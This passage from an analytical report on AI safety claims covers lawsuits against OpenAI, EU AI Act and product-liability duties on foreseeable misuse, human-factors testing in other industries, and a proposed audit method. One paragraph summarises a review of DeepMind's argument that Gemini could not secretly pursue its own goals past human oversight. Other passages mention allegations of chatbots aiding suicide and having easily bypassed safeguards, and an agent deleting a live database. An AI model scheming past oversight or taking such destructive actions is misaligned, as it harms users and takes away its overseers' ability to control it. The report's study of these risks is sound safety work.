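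OpenAI also won on two other grounds. Walters had not shown that the company was at fault under either the negligence standard or the stricter one for public figures, and the judge noted its efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. Walters also had no damages he could recover, since the only person who read the story hadn't believed it. So although the disclaimers were important, OpenAI could have won without them.

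The reader in *Walters* doubted the answer, checked it against the original document and discarded it, as OpenAI asks of its users. The court was therefore ruling on a case in which the condition of use was met. The ruling is little guide to what would have happened if a less careful journalist had published the accusation, or if an employer had turned Walters down for a job because of it.

The type of claim mattered too. In defamation, the court decides how a reasonable reader would understand the words, so a warning that they may be false is directly relevant. A design claim requires the court to decide whether the developer should have built something safer for the people likely to use it, and even a complete and clear warning may not settle that, as the Texas mechanic's case shows. OpenAI can fairly cite *Walters* to show that courts take its disclaimers seriously, but *Walters* would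 be a poor precedent for a case like *Raine*.

### Suing over the claim of safety

States can also challenge a developer's safety claims without proving that the product injured a particular person. Most have consumer-protection laws against deceptive business practices, many modelled on federal law. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The commission also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. Depending on the state, an attorney general can seek fines and a court order to change the practice.

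On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, without basis, that harmful products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states place varying emphasis on what OpenAI told parents. They also object to the impression that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" and to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app.

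The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so eight complaints shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. They allege help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and safeguards that are easy to bypass. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and took too little care to find out which users were children. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

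Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by answering a statement from OpenAI's parental controls page with "Not so." The page is a shrewd target because parents read it for reassurance and may let a child use ChatGPT as a result. If the page implied more protection than the controls provided, the state would not need to show that any particular child was harmed.

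Misuse is a much weaker defence to a deception claim than to a design claim, where OpenAI can argue that a user caused his own injury by breaking the rules. The harm in a deception case is that people were misled, and a parent who believed OpenAI's reassurance has not misused anything. Evidence that many teenagers predictably break the conditions might even help the states, if OpenAI knew this and still called the product safe for teenagers.

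Putting the conditions in the terms of use may not help much either. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, fine print might not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. This rule is realistic for chatbots, since research on licence agreements shows that almost nobody opens them. A developer would do better to state the condition beside the claim, for example that the alerts work only after a parent links the account and may miss a crisis.

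OpenAI has reasonable defenses. Courts generally don't treat vague praise as a factual claim, and a line such as "We build with safety first" may be too general to prove false. The company also tells users in ChatGPT that answers can be wrong. "Safe" rarely means free of all risk, and people understand that a car advertised as safe can still crash. The states will have an easier time with specific statements, such as an age rating or a description of when parents receive alerts, because a court can compare those with what the product did.

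A state victory could lead companies to publish less about safety, for fear that any statement might end up in a complaint, and outsiders would then have less to check. The rule that a claim needs a reasonable basis offers a way to avoid this, because it penalises companies for making claims without evidence, not for describing a product's limits. A developer that published its condition of use and a measured compliance rate would be much harder to accuse of deception than one that only called its product safe.

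## What misuse must developers plan for under European law?

American courts usually consider misuse after an injury, while the European Union (EU) also regulates it in advance. Its AI Act requires providers of certain systems to plan for predictable misuse before selling them, and a new directive on product liability lets people claim compensation when defective software injures them. Providers' duties under the AI Act depend heavily on what they say a system is for, but they have much less control over their liability under the directive.

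### What counts as misuse

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation help establish the purpose. Someone who ignores a condition of use is therefore using the system outside its intended purpose.

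The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Recital 65, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's binding articles, uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a company might sell a tool that ranks job applicants, with instructions that a recruiter must read every application before rejecting it. A busy recruiter who rejects the bottom half unread is misusing the tool in a way that almost anyone could have predicted.

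### What the provider has to do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, which this one would normally be, to estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. Although no article explicitly requires a compliance rate, a provider can hardly estimate that likelihood without some idea of how many recruiters skip the reading.

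The provider must then reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, through design as far as technically feasible, and otherwise through other controls, information and training. It must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect of its customers. The ranking tool might, for example, refuse to record a rejection until the recruiter has opened the application. This wouldn't guarantee that the recruiter read the application, but it would reduce the risk more than an instruction in the manual would.

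However, Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. One line calls for measures against the risks that the provider identified in intended use. On a literal reading, the provider would have to estimate the harm from unread applications but not reduce it. A broader reading is more convincing, because a later paragraph covers all the risks the provider identified and evaluated, and Recital 65 also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse. But a recital can't override an article, and Recital 65 says that providers need not give a system extra training to deal with misuse.

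Testing has a similar weakness. Providers must test against thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the ranking tool could pass if its provider assumes that recruiters read everything. The Act is clearer about the provider's duties after release, which include monitoring the system and using the data to look for other risks.

### Who has to supervise

Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. It also requires the provider to enable the people in charge of oversight "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

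Awareness is a modest goal, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful than those who did not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the Act should require only awareness instead of regulating the bias itself, which also depends on the system's design and the setting where people use it. Compliance is also hard to check, because traditional tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a system has a stop button than to confirm that somebody would press it in time.

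The Act also gives duties to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a system. Under Article 26, the employer in the example must take measures to ensure its staff follow the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

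This strengthens the provider's case for relying on the condition, because its customer now has a legal duty to comply. The provider still needs to measure the compliance rate, since the lawyers who filed invented citations also had a duty to check them. The case is no stronger for consumer products, because the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, nobody has a duty under Article 26 to supervise a chatbot when a woman at home asks it about her medicine.

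### Which systems the duties cover, and when

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

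The duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

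| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| New product liability rules | 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

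Most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell the ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design afterwards without estimating the risk from misuse.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable of these models carry "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health or safety. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk whatever they say the model is for.

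Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to monitor a model after release and to report to the EU's AI Office how people have used it and how the company expects them to use it. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, and gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The last method is close to measuring compliance, although the Code doesn't require a compliance rate.

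The company must also make someone responsible for acting on what it learns. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works.

The Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. It also focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider other large-scale risks to public health, but a company could follow the Code without ever counting how many people act on a wrong answer about a medicine.

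### A chatbot that forbids medical reliance

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot in the EU, and its terms forbid relying on it for medical advice. Many people ask it medical questions anyway, as surveys of existing chatbots would lead the company to expect. This looks like a clear case of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Yet Article 9 may not require the company to plan for this misuse. The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the company has excluded medicine from that purpose. If it accepted medical questions as an intended use, it could face all the high-risk duties, including the duty to plan for misuse.

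The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does. Under one of the Regulation's recitals, general-purpose software isn't a medical device merely because somebody uses it in healthcare. The AI Act doesn't widen the definition of a medical device. If a chatbot isn't a medical device, medical use alone will usually not make it high-risk, although Annex III does include systems for emergency patient triage.

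However, the provider must exclude high-risk uses consistently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that merely excluding these uses in the terms of service is "insufficient" if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. An advertisement in which a mother asks the chatbot about her child's fever would count against the company, even if its terms excluded such uses.

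The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as in effect presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks this may set a high bar for providers. The objection is reasonable, because a general chatbot can help with recruitment, exam marking and many other sensitive tasks. It would be odd to regulate a tool that people mostly use to draft emails as though it had been built to select job applicants. However, if a chatbot did become high-risk through its recruitment uses, its provider would arguably have to plan for medical misuse too, because Article 9 covers the risks of the whole system. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

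The original company's wording also matters if a clinic adapts the chatbot to assess patients. A business that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Since the Omnibus, the original company must normally give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing and information about known ways the system fails. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A restriction meant to prevent dangerous use could therefore leave the clinic with less information about the dangers.

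For one kind of harm, a provider can't escape by rewording the purpose. The ban on AI-generated sexual images applies even to a system that the provider never intended for them, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider has to take foreseeable misuse into account, and the Omnibus explains that this includes predictable ways of getting round the safeguards. Usage restrictions can be one of the safeguards, but together the measures must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A rule that users ignore wouldn't be enough. (The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would still fall outside it.)

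### If the answer injures someone

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes a manufacturer liable for injury from a defective product without proof of negligence. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, online services and AI systems among the products the directive covers, which largely settles whether ChatGPT is a product in Europe.

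If the chatbot wrongly tells a man that he can safely combine two medicines and he ends up in hospital, the company could still argue that his injury came from information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied this distinction under the old directive in 2021. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The man has a better argument than that reader did, because the chatbot's software generated the advice, while the newspaper only printed it. Courts haven't yet decided the point under the new rules.

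If the claim survives that objection, the court will ask whether the chatbot was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, given its presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article refers only to use, but under a recital, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Asking a chatbot about two medicines is probably misuse of this kind.

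The same recital says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This resembles the American rule that a warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. The company can still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to be right every time. A product also isn't defective under the Directive merely because a better one exists.

A term that excludes liability for medical advice won't protect the company either, because the Directive doesn't allow a manufacturer to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the man's own fault contributed to his injury. The company could argue that he ignored a clear instruction in the terms to ask a pharmacist.

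The Directive helps claimants because defects in AI systems are difficult to prove. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties may only have to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Fewer such rules apply to a chatbot if the company has worded its intended purpose to keep it out of the high-risk category, so claimants have fewer grounds for this presumption.

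The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a lawyer's fine for citing an invented case.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An older chatbot could come under them if a later update changes it substantially, as a switch to a new model might. Member states must pass their own laws by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the man's claim will depend on his country's law. If his country misses the deadline, he generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they couldn't rewrite a law that clearly excludes software.

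## How do other industries test the behaviour they assume?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risk from foreseeable misuse, but it doesn't specify how. Medical device manufacturers, carmakers and chemical companies have dealt with similar problems for decades, and each industry has its own way of deciding how far to rely on the user.

### Medical devices: watching people try

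Before a risky medical device goes on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence that people can use it without causing serious harm. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes how to get that evidence. The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrong or skipped them. It then tests early versions of the device and fixes the problems it finds.

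The manufacturer then runs human-factors validation, in which people who resemble the real users perform every critical task with the final design. It should recruit at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. Its own employees can't normally take part. Nobody may coach the participants, and they get only the training that real users would get, followed by a gap in which they can forget some of it. Observers record errors and near misses, then interview the participants to find the causes. If the design caused a serious error, the manufacturer should change the design and test it again. It can rely on a clearer manual or more training instead only if it shows that these work.

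The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026 but left this process largely unchanged, according to Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance*. IEC 62366, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, also requires usability tests. Manufacturers can't test every procedure even for a single device, so *Optimal Usability Test Procedure Generation for Medical Devices* recommends concentrating on high-risk tasks.

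Emergent BioSolutions makes Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, and wanted to sell it without a prescription to people who might never have seen it. According to FDA (2023), the company gave the spray to 71 people, including teenagers and opioid users, and asked them to treat a manikin that stood in for a relative who had overdosed, while a film played in the background as a distraction.

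The carton had five numbered steps, the first two on the side and the other three on the back. Many participants turned to the back and started at step 3, "Call 911", before giving the first dose, which could delay the drug in a real overdose. The instructions were accurate, so a company that checked only their wording would have missed the problem. The FDA also thought the test was too easy, because participants had unlimited time to read the carton beforehand and the moderators reminded them to use the directions.

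The company proposed swapping the two panels, but had no plans to test the change. In February 2023, it showed the FDA's advisers another design, with all the steps on one panel. Citeline's *Green Light For First OTC Naloxone In US* reports that it hadn't tested that one either. The advisers still voted 19 to 0 in favour of selling Narcan without a prescription. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) summarises their view as "don't let perfect be the enemy of good". The FDA approved the spray in March. This was a reasonable decision about a drug that saves lives and does little harm to someone who doesn't need it. It also shows that a regulator can find and record a weakness in how people use a product and still approve it.

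The FDA describes this kind of validation test as mainly qualitative, because its purpose is to find out which part of the design leads people into error. It doesn't measure a compliance rate, and 15 participants are too few to show how often an error happens. If 5% of users make a certain mistake, there is only a 54% chance that it will appear in a test with 15 people. If all 15 perform a task correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%.

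The FDA uses percentages to test whether people understand a label. It tested a model label for naloxone on 710 people, with a pass mark for each message. For the instruction to call 911 immediately, the lower end of the confidence interval had to reach 90%. The instruction was understood by 90.3% of participants, but the lower end of the interval was 87.9%, so it narrowly failed. Among people with limited literacy, only 81.4% understood it. AI developers could set similar pass marks for the conditions in their safety claims, though understanding an instruction is easier than following it in an emergency.

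Some users understand a condition and still ignore it. In one of the FDA's examples, users of a blood glucose meter read a warning to disinfect the skin before pricking it, knew about the risk of infection, and skipped the step because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA accepts the remaining risk because a further redesign probably wouldn't change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. An AI developer could make the same argument when users ignore a condition, but it would first have to show that it had looked for a better design.

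### Cars: somebody has to confirm the assumption

A car-parts supplier often designs a part before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems, lets the supplier make assumptions about the car and its driver, provided it writes them down. The carmaker must then establish that these "assumptions of use" hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, somebody has to change the part or the car.

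Suppose a supplier sells a lane-keeping unit on the assumption that drivers will take over within two seconds of a warning tone. A carmaker that wants to put the unit in a noisy delivery van has to find out whether drivers can hear the tone. If they typically take four seconds to take over, the supplier's safety argument doesn't cover the van, even though the unit works as designed.

Model cards for open-weight models contain similar assumptions. Meta, for example, expects downstream developers to add safeguards. But a carmaker has to check its supplier's assumptions as part of its own safety case, while a downstream developer can ignore Meta's.

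ISO 26262 also classifies system failures by how many drivers could prevent an accident. A failure is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could normally avoid harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and difficult or impossible to control if fewer could. The less controllable the failure, the stricter the engineering requirements. A carmaker that relies on drivers to intervene must therefore commit to a rough estimate of how many would succeed, whereas no AI developer's terms of use contain such an estimate.

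A second standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has failed, such as when sensors can't cope with certain conditions or drivers misuse the car in reasonably foreseeable ways. Engineers consider how a driver might go wrong, for example by misunderstanding what the system does, misjudging a situation, or choosing to ignore a rule. They then look for situations in which each of these would be dangerous, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the result. The work continues after the car goes on sale, since drivers may misuse it in ways nobody predicted.

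For a system that steers for long periods, the list would obviously include a driver who trusts it and picks up a phone. Analysts would ask how the car could detect this, and whether the detector measures attention or only something easy to measure. The steering-wheel check in Tesla's Autopilot was weak because it measured something easy instead of attention. The standard largely excludes deliberate tampering, so it is less useful for dealing with people who try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

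### Chemical plants: limited credit for the operator

Chemical companies quantify human reliability. In layers-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something could start to go wrong, then reduce that figure for each independent safeguard that might stop it. Suppose a petrol tank would overflow once in 10 years without safeguards, and the company will accept one overflow in 100,000 years. Together, the safeguards must make overflows 10,000 times less frequent.

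One common safeguard is an alarm that tells an operator to stop the flow. If the risk must fall by a factor of 10,000 and the company claims that the operator reduces it by a factor of 100, its other equipment has to provide only the remaining factor of 100. If the company claims a factor of 10 for the operator, the equipment has to provide a factor of 1,000. The company can therefore save money on equipment by overestimating how reliably its operators respond.

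British guidance usually limits the credit for an operator's response to an alarm to a tenfold reduction in risk. Operators typically fail to act correctly on 1 demand in 10, and on 1 in 100 at best, according to technical guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A company can claim a larger reduction, but HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* then treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a much more demanding standard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a hundredfold reduction.

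Even the tenfold credit has conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires that operators have enough time to stop the flow safely and that the alarm not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. If a broken gauge let the tank overfill, an alarm from the same gauge gets no credit. The company also has to keep showing that its operators perform as claimed, using practical tests comparable to those for hardware. If it relies on staff to spot an overflow themselves, "occasional and ad hoc" checks get no credit.

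Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that the operator must be physically capable of the action. It also notes that operators are almost always busy with something else when an alarm sounds, so a test in which they sit waiting for the alarm would overstate how well they respond.

Companies do not always apply the method well. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses from British fuel storage sites in detail. At one site, ships delivered kerosene and ethanol, and an alarm sounded in the control room and on the jetty. The operator had to contact the ship and the staff on site, who would stop the pumps and close the valves. That single "operator response" depended on several people and a working line of communication.

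Chambers and colleagues found that most of the analyses used some inappropriate or very uncertain data. Some companies also divided an error into several steps and treated the steps as independent, which can make an accident look far too unlikely. If three independent checks each miss 1 problem in 10, only 1 problem in 1,000 will get past all three. If the same tired person does all three checks, the figure could be close to 1 in 10. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it treats a user reading the plan, approving the commands and reviewing the result as three independent safeguards.

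A tenfold cap would make many conditional safety claims about AI much more modest. In the earlier chatbot example, perfect checking cut the number of harmful outcomes from 100 in 10,000 to 5. Under the cap, the developer could claim a reduction to 10 at most, and only with evidence that users checked about 95% of answers. The 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's study of approval prompts would justify a reduction factor of only about 1.2.

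The factor of ten is a rounded figure for trained staff who respond to a clear alarm. It would be generous for a member of the public who has no training and gets no alarm when a chatbot is wrong. The principle behind the number is more useful to an auditor than the number itself. By default, a company gets limited credit for human behaviour, and it must produce evidence to get more.

### Design first, warnings last

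All these industries would rather remove a danger than warn people about it. The FDA cites ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which ranks safe design first, protective measures such as guards and alerts second, and information such as warnings and training third. Safety standards for machinery use much the same order, and Article 9 of the AI Act broadly follows it.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a dialysis machine with two identical ports. A user swaps the fresh and used fluid connections, which could be fatal. The manufacturer could make the labels more distinctive, but it would then have to test whether people still mixed up the ports. Or it could give the ports different connectors, which would make the mistake impossible. The FDA lists no further user test for that fix, because the fix doesn't depend on what the user does.

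The FDA's main argument for the ranking is that warnings depend on memory. People forget their training, and the manual may be in a drawer when someone needs it. Accident statistics also support the ranking. Parents had long known to keep medicines out of reach, but the economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had still cut deaths of American children under five from swallowing prescription medicines by up to 45%, compared with the number he projected without it. The contraceptive implant's low typical-use failure rate is further evidence for the ranking.

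This evidence supports the ranking as a starting point, but it doesn't prove that every design change beats every warning. People defeat some design changes, for example by propping open safety gates or leaving child-resistant caps loose. The FDA lists automating tasks that people often get wrong by hand among the safest kinds of design, but automation can create the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. The FDA also still wants warnings wherever the design can't remove the hazard completely.

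Approval prompts are hard to place in this order. The FDA counts warning screens and alerts as protective measures, which rank above the manual. But a prompt that a user can dismiss with one click still depends on her attention, much as a written warning does. A block on permanently deleting files would rank higher because it works whether or not she is paying attention.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI?

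Some AI products already go through these tests. For *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, researchers in Seoul recruited 22 intensive-care nurses to try the system. The nurses had 15 minutes of training and a 10-minute break before they began. The researchers knew who would use the system, where, and for what.

A general chatbot has no such limits. People use it to write poems, dose medicines and delete files, so nobody can list every critical task. But a developer can test the conditions it has already written down without a complete list. If it tells people to check medical answers, it can test whether they do. Incident reports can supply other scenarios. *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring*, for example, drew scenarios from the FDA's database of problems with similar devices.

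The lack of a fixed user group is a less serious obstacle. Almost anyone might use a naloxone spray, but its manufacturer still tested four groups. A chatbot developer could start with the groups for whom a failure would matter most, such as teenagers or people without a doctor. People in crisis would be much harder to recruit, and a simulation could not ethically reproduce what they are going through.

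Frequent updates are harder to handle. In a presentation on new guidance, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said a company needs to submit only a short statement if it improves the algorithm in lesion-detection software without changing what users see or do. A company that gives an infusion pump a new touchscreen should submit a new validation study.

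This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests for every small change, but it doesn't suit chatbots well. A new model can change how people behave even when the screen stays the same. It may sound more confident, ask fewer questions, or make mistakes so rarely that users stop looking for them. The developer should therefore treat a change of model as a possible change to the user interface, and repeat at least a few of the most important tests.

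AI developers' logs are clearly better than a laboratory study of 15 people for measuring how often users take actions that the product records. Logs can capture every approval, refusal and changed setting across millions of real sessions, whereas a company that sells nasal sprays learns about most mistakes only if somebody reports them. Anthropic could count the users who had switched off their prompts because its product recorded that choice. Developers can also compare two designs on real users within days.

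This is a strong reply, and it weakens any excuse for not knowing the compliance rate. But logs record what people click, and many conditions of use concern what they read, understand or do elsewhere. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, the log will be the same whether she then calls a pharmacist or takes the tablets. The FDA combines observation with interviews because people sometimes make errors without noticing, or succeed while badly confused. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs from other people's copies.

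## How would an audit of the conditions work?

Medical device makers watch people use a product before they sell it, and chemical companies estimate how often an operator will fail. An auditor of a conditional safety claim about AI has to do similar work, finding out how people behave and then calculating whether the claim still holds. Researchers have published methods for parts of this work, but we know of no method that covers all of it.

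### What published methods already cover

Most of these methods concern safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most often consist of conditional claims supported by test results. At most a tenth of the studies linked those claims to monitoring after release. Without that link, a developer has no planned way of noticing that a condition has stopped holding.

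Outside reviewers can find conditions that a developer left vague. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a single published argument that took about four person-months. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from doing so. The reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't described how this oversight worked in practice, and that an AI may produce more output than people can review. They also pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update affected 8.5 million computers even though nobody was hiding anything. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. However, the reviewers assessed only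 the argument and didn't measure how often DeepMind's staff would catch a bad action.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a quicker audit that scores a developer's public documents in eight weighted categories, including how well they describe the threat, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The framework explicitly measures the quality of the documents, not the safety of the system. A document with no monitoring plan could still score 88 out of 100 if it did everything else perfectly.

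The proposal that comes closest to testing people is about governments' use of algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Green would require an agency to show that its oversight works before adopting an algorithm. Developers would first run laboratory experiments on lay people, then test the staff who will use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring those staff afterwards. Green argues that until the agency has this evidence, everyone should assume the oversight is ineffective.

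Evaluations with real users supply the missing evidence about behaviour. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) proposes tests for harms that arise between a person and a system and may not be visible in the model's output alone. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots was one such test. AI companies probably have more of this evidence than they publish. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, and those in industry said they evaluated their systems with user logs, user feedback and deliberate attacks instead of published benchmarks. That sample is tiny, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also cites an analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

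The procedure below combines these methods with some steps of our own.

| Step | The auditor's task | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every condition the claim relies on, including unstated ones | Published reviews of safety cases |
| 2 | Restate each condition as observable behaviour | Adapted from research on human oversight |
| 3 | Measure the compliance rate | Published methods from several fields |
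| 4 | Calculate the typical-use risk | Adapted from contraception research |
| 5 | Find the compliance rate that the claim needs | Our synthesis |
| 6 | Keep the condition, enforce it, design it out or restate the claim | Safety engineers' order of remedies, with our decision rule |
| 7 | Repeat after the product or its use changes | Published proposal for AI audits |

### Finding the conditions and making them observable

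The auditor starts with the exact words of the claim and asks what a person would have to do, know or have for it to be true. The claim "Approval prompts keep users safe" obviously depends on people reading the prompts. It also depends on the prompts being switched on, the user understanding commands, and the prompt text showing what the command will do.

Auditors can look for unstated conditions by imagining that somebody got hurt even though everything in the developer's documents was accurate, and then explaining how it happened. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out their own routes to harm before they look at the developer's, so that the developer's list doesn't limit theirs. Developers could reduce this work by stating their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% for explaining its assumptions, because the company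 admitted that its safety cases needed many of them but didn't say exactly what they were.

In step 2, the auditor turns each condition into behaviour that a log or an observer could record. "Supervise the agent" is too vague to record. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found four kinds of oversight among developers: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. Each kind would have its own compliance rate, and the auditor has to choose the kind that the safety claim depends on. If the danger is that an agent deletes a live database, reviewing the result afterwards would not prevent it.

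*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, or picking out the few signs of trouble from everything else. An auditor can therefore count how many dangerous actions the user stops and how many harmless ones she stops by mistake. The second count is necessary because a user who refused every request would stop every dangerous action but never finish her work. The user must also be able to see a sign of danger in time to stop the action. If a prompt shows an ordinary command that starts a harmful script, she has nothing to detect, and the auditor can record the condition as impossible to meet in that case without testing anybody.

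The wording chosen in step 2 changes what p and r1 mean in the later calculations. If the condition is "read the command", p is the share of commands that people read, and r1 includes the dangers that they read but fail to recognise. If the condition is "refuse dangerous commands", p is the share of dangerous commands that they refuse, and r1 is close to zero. Either version works, but an auditor who took p from the first and r1 from the second would be assuming that everyone who reads a dangerous command refuses it.

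### Measuring the compliance rate

No single method measures compliance well.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Product logs | What people click, across all users | Reading, understanding and anything done outside the product |
| Planted tests | Whether people catch a known problem | Real stakes, and any problem the auditor didn't think to plant |
| Field experiments | How a change in the product affects real users | Rare harms and slow changes in habits |
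| Surveys | Reasons, and behaviour outside the product | Lapses that people forget or don't notice |
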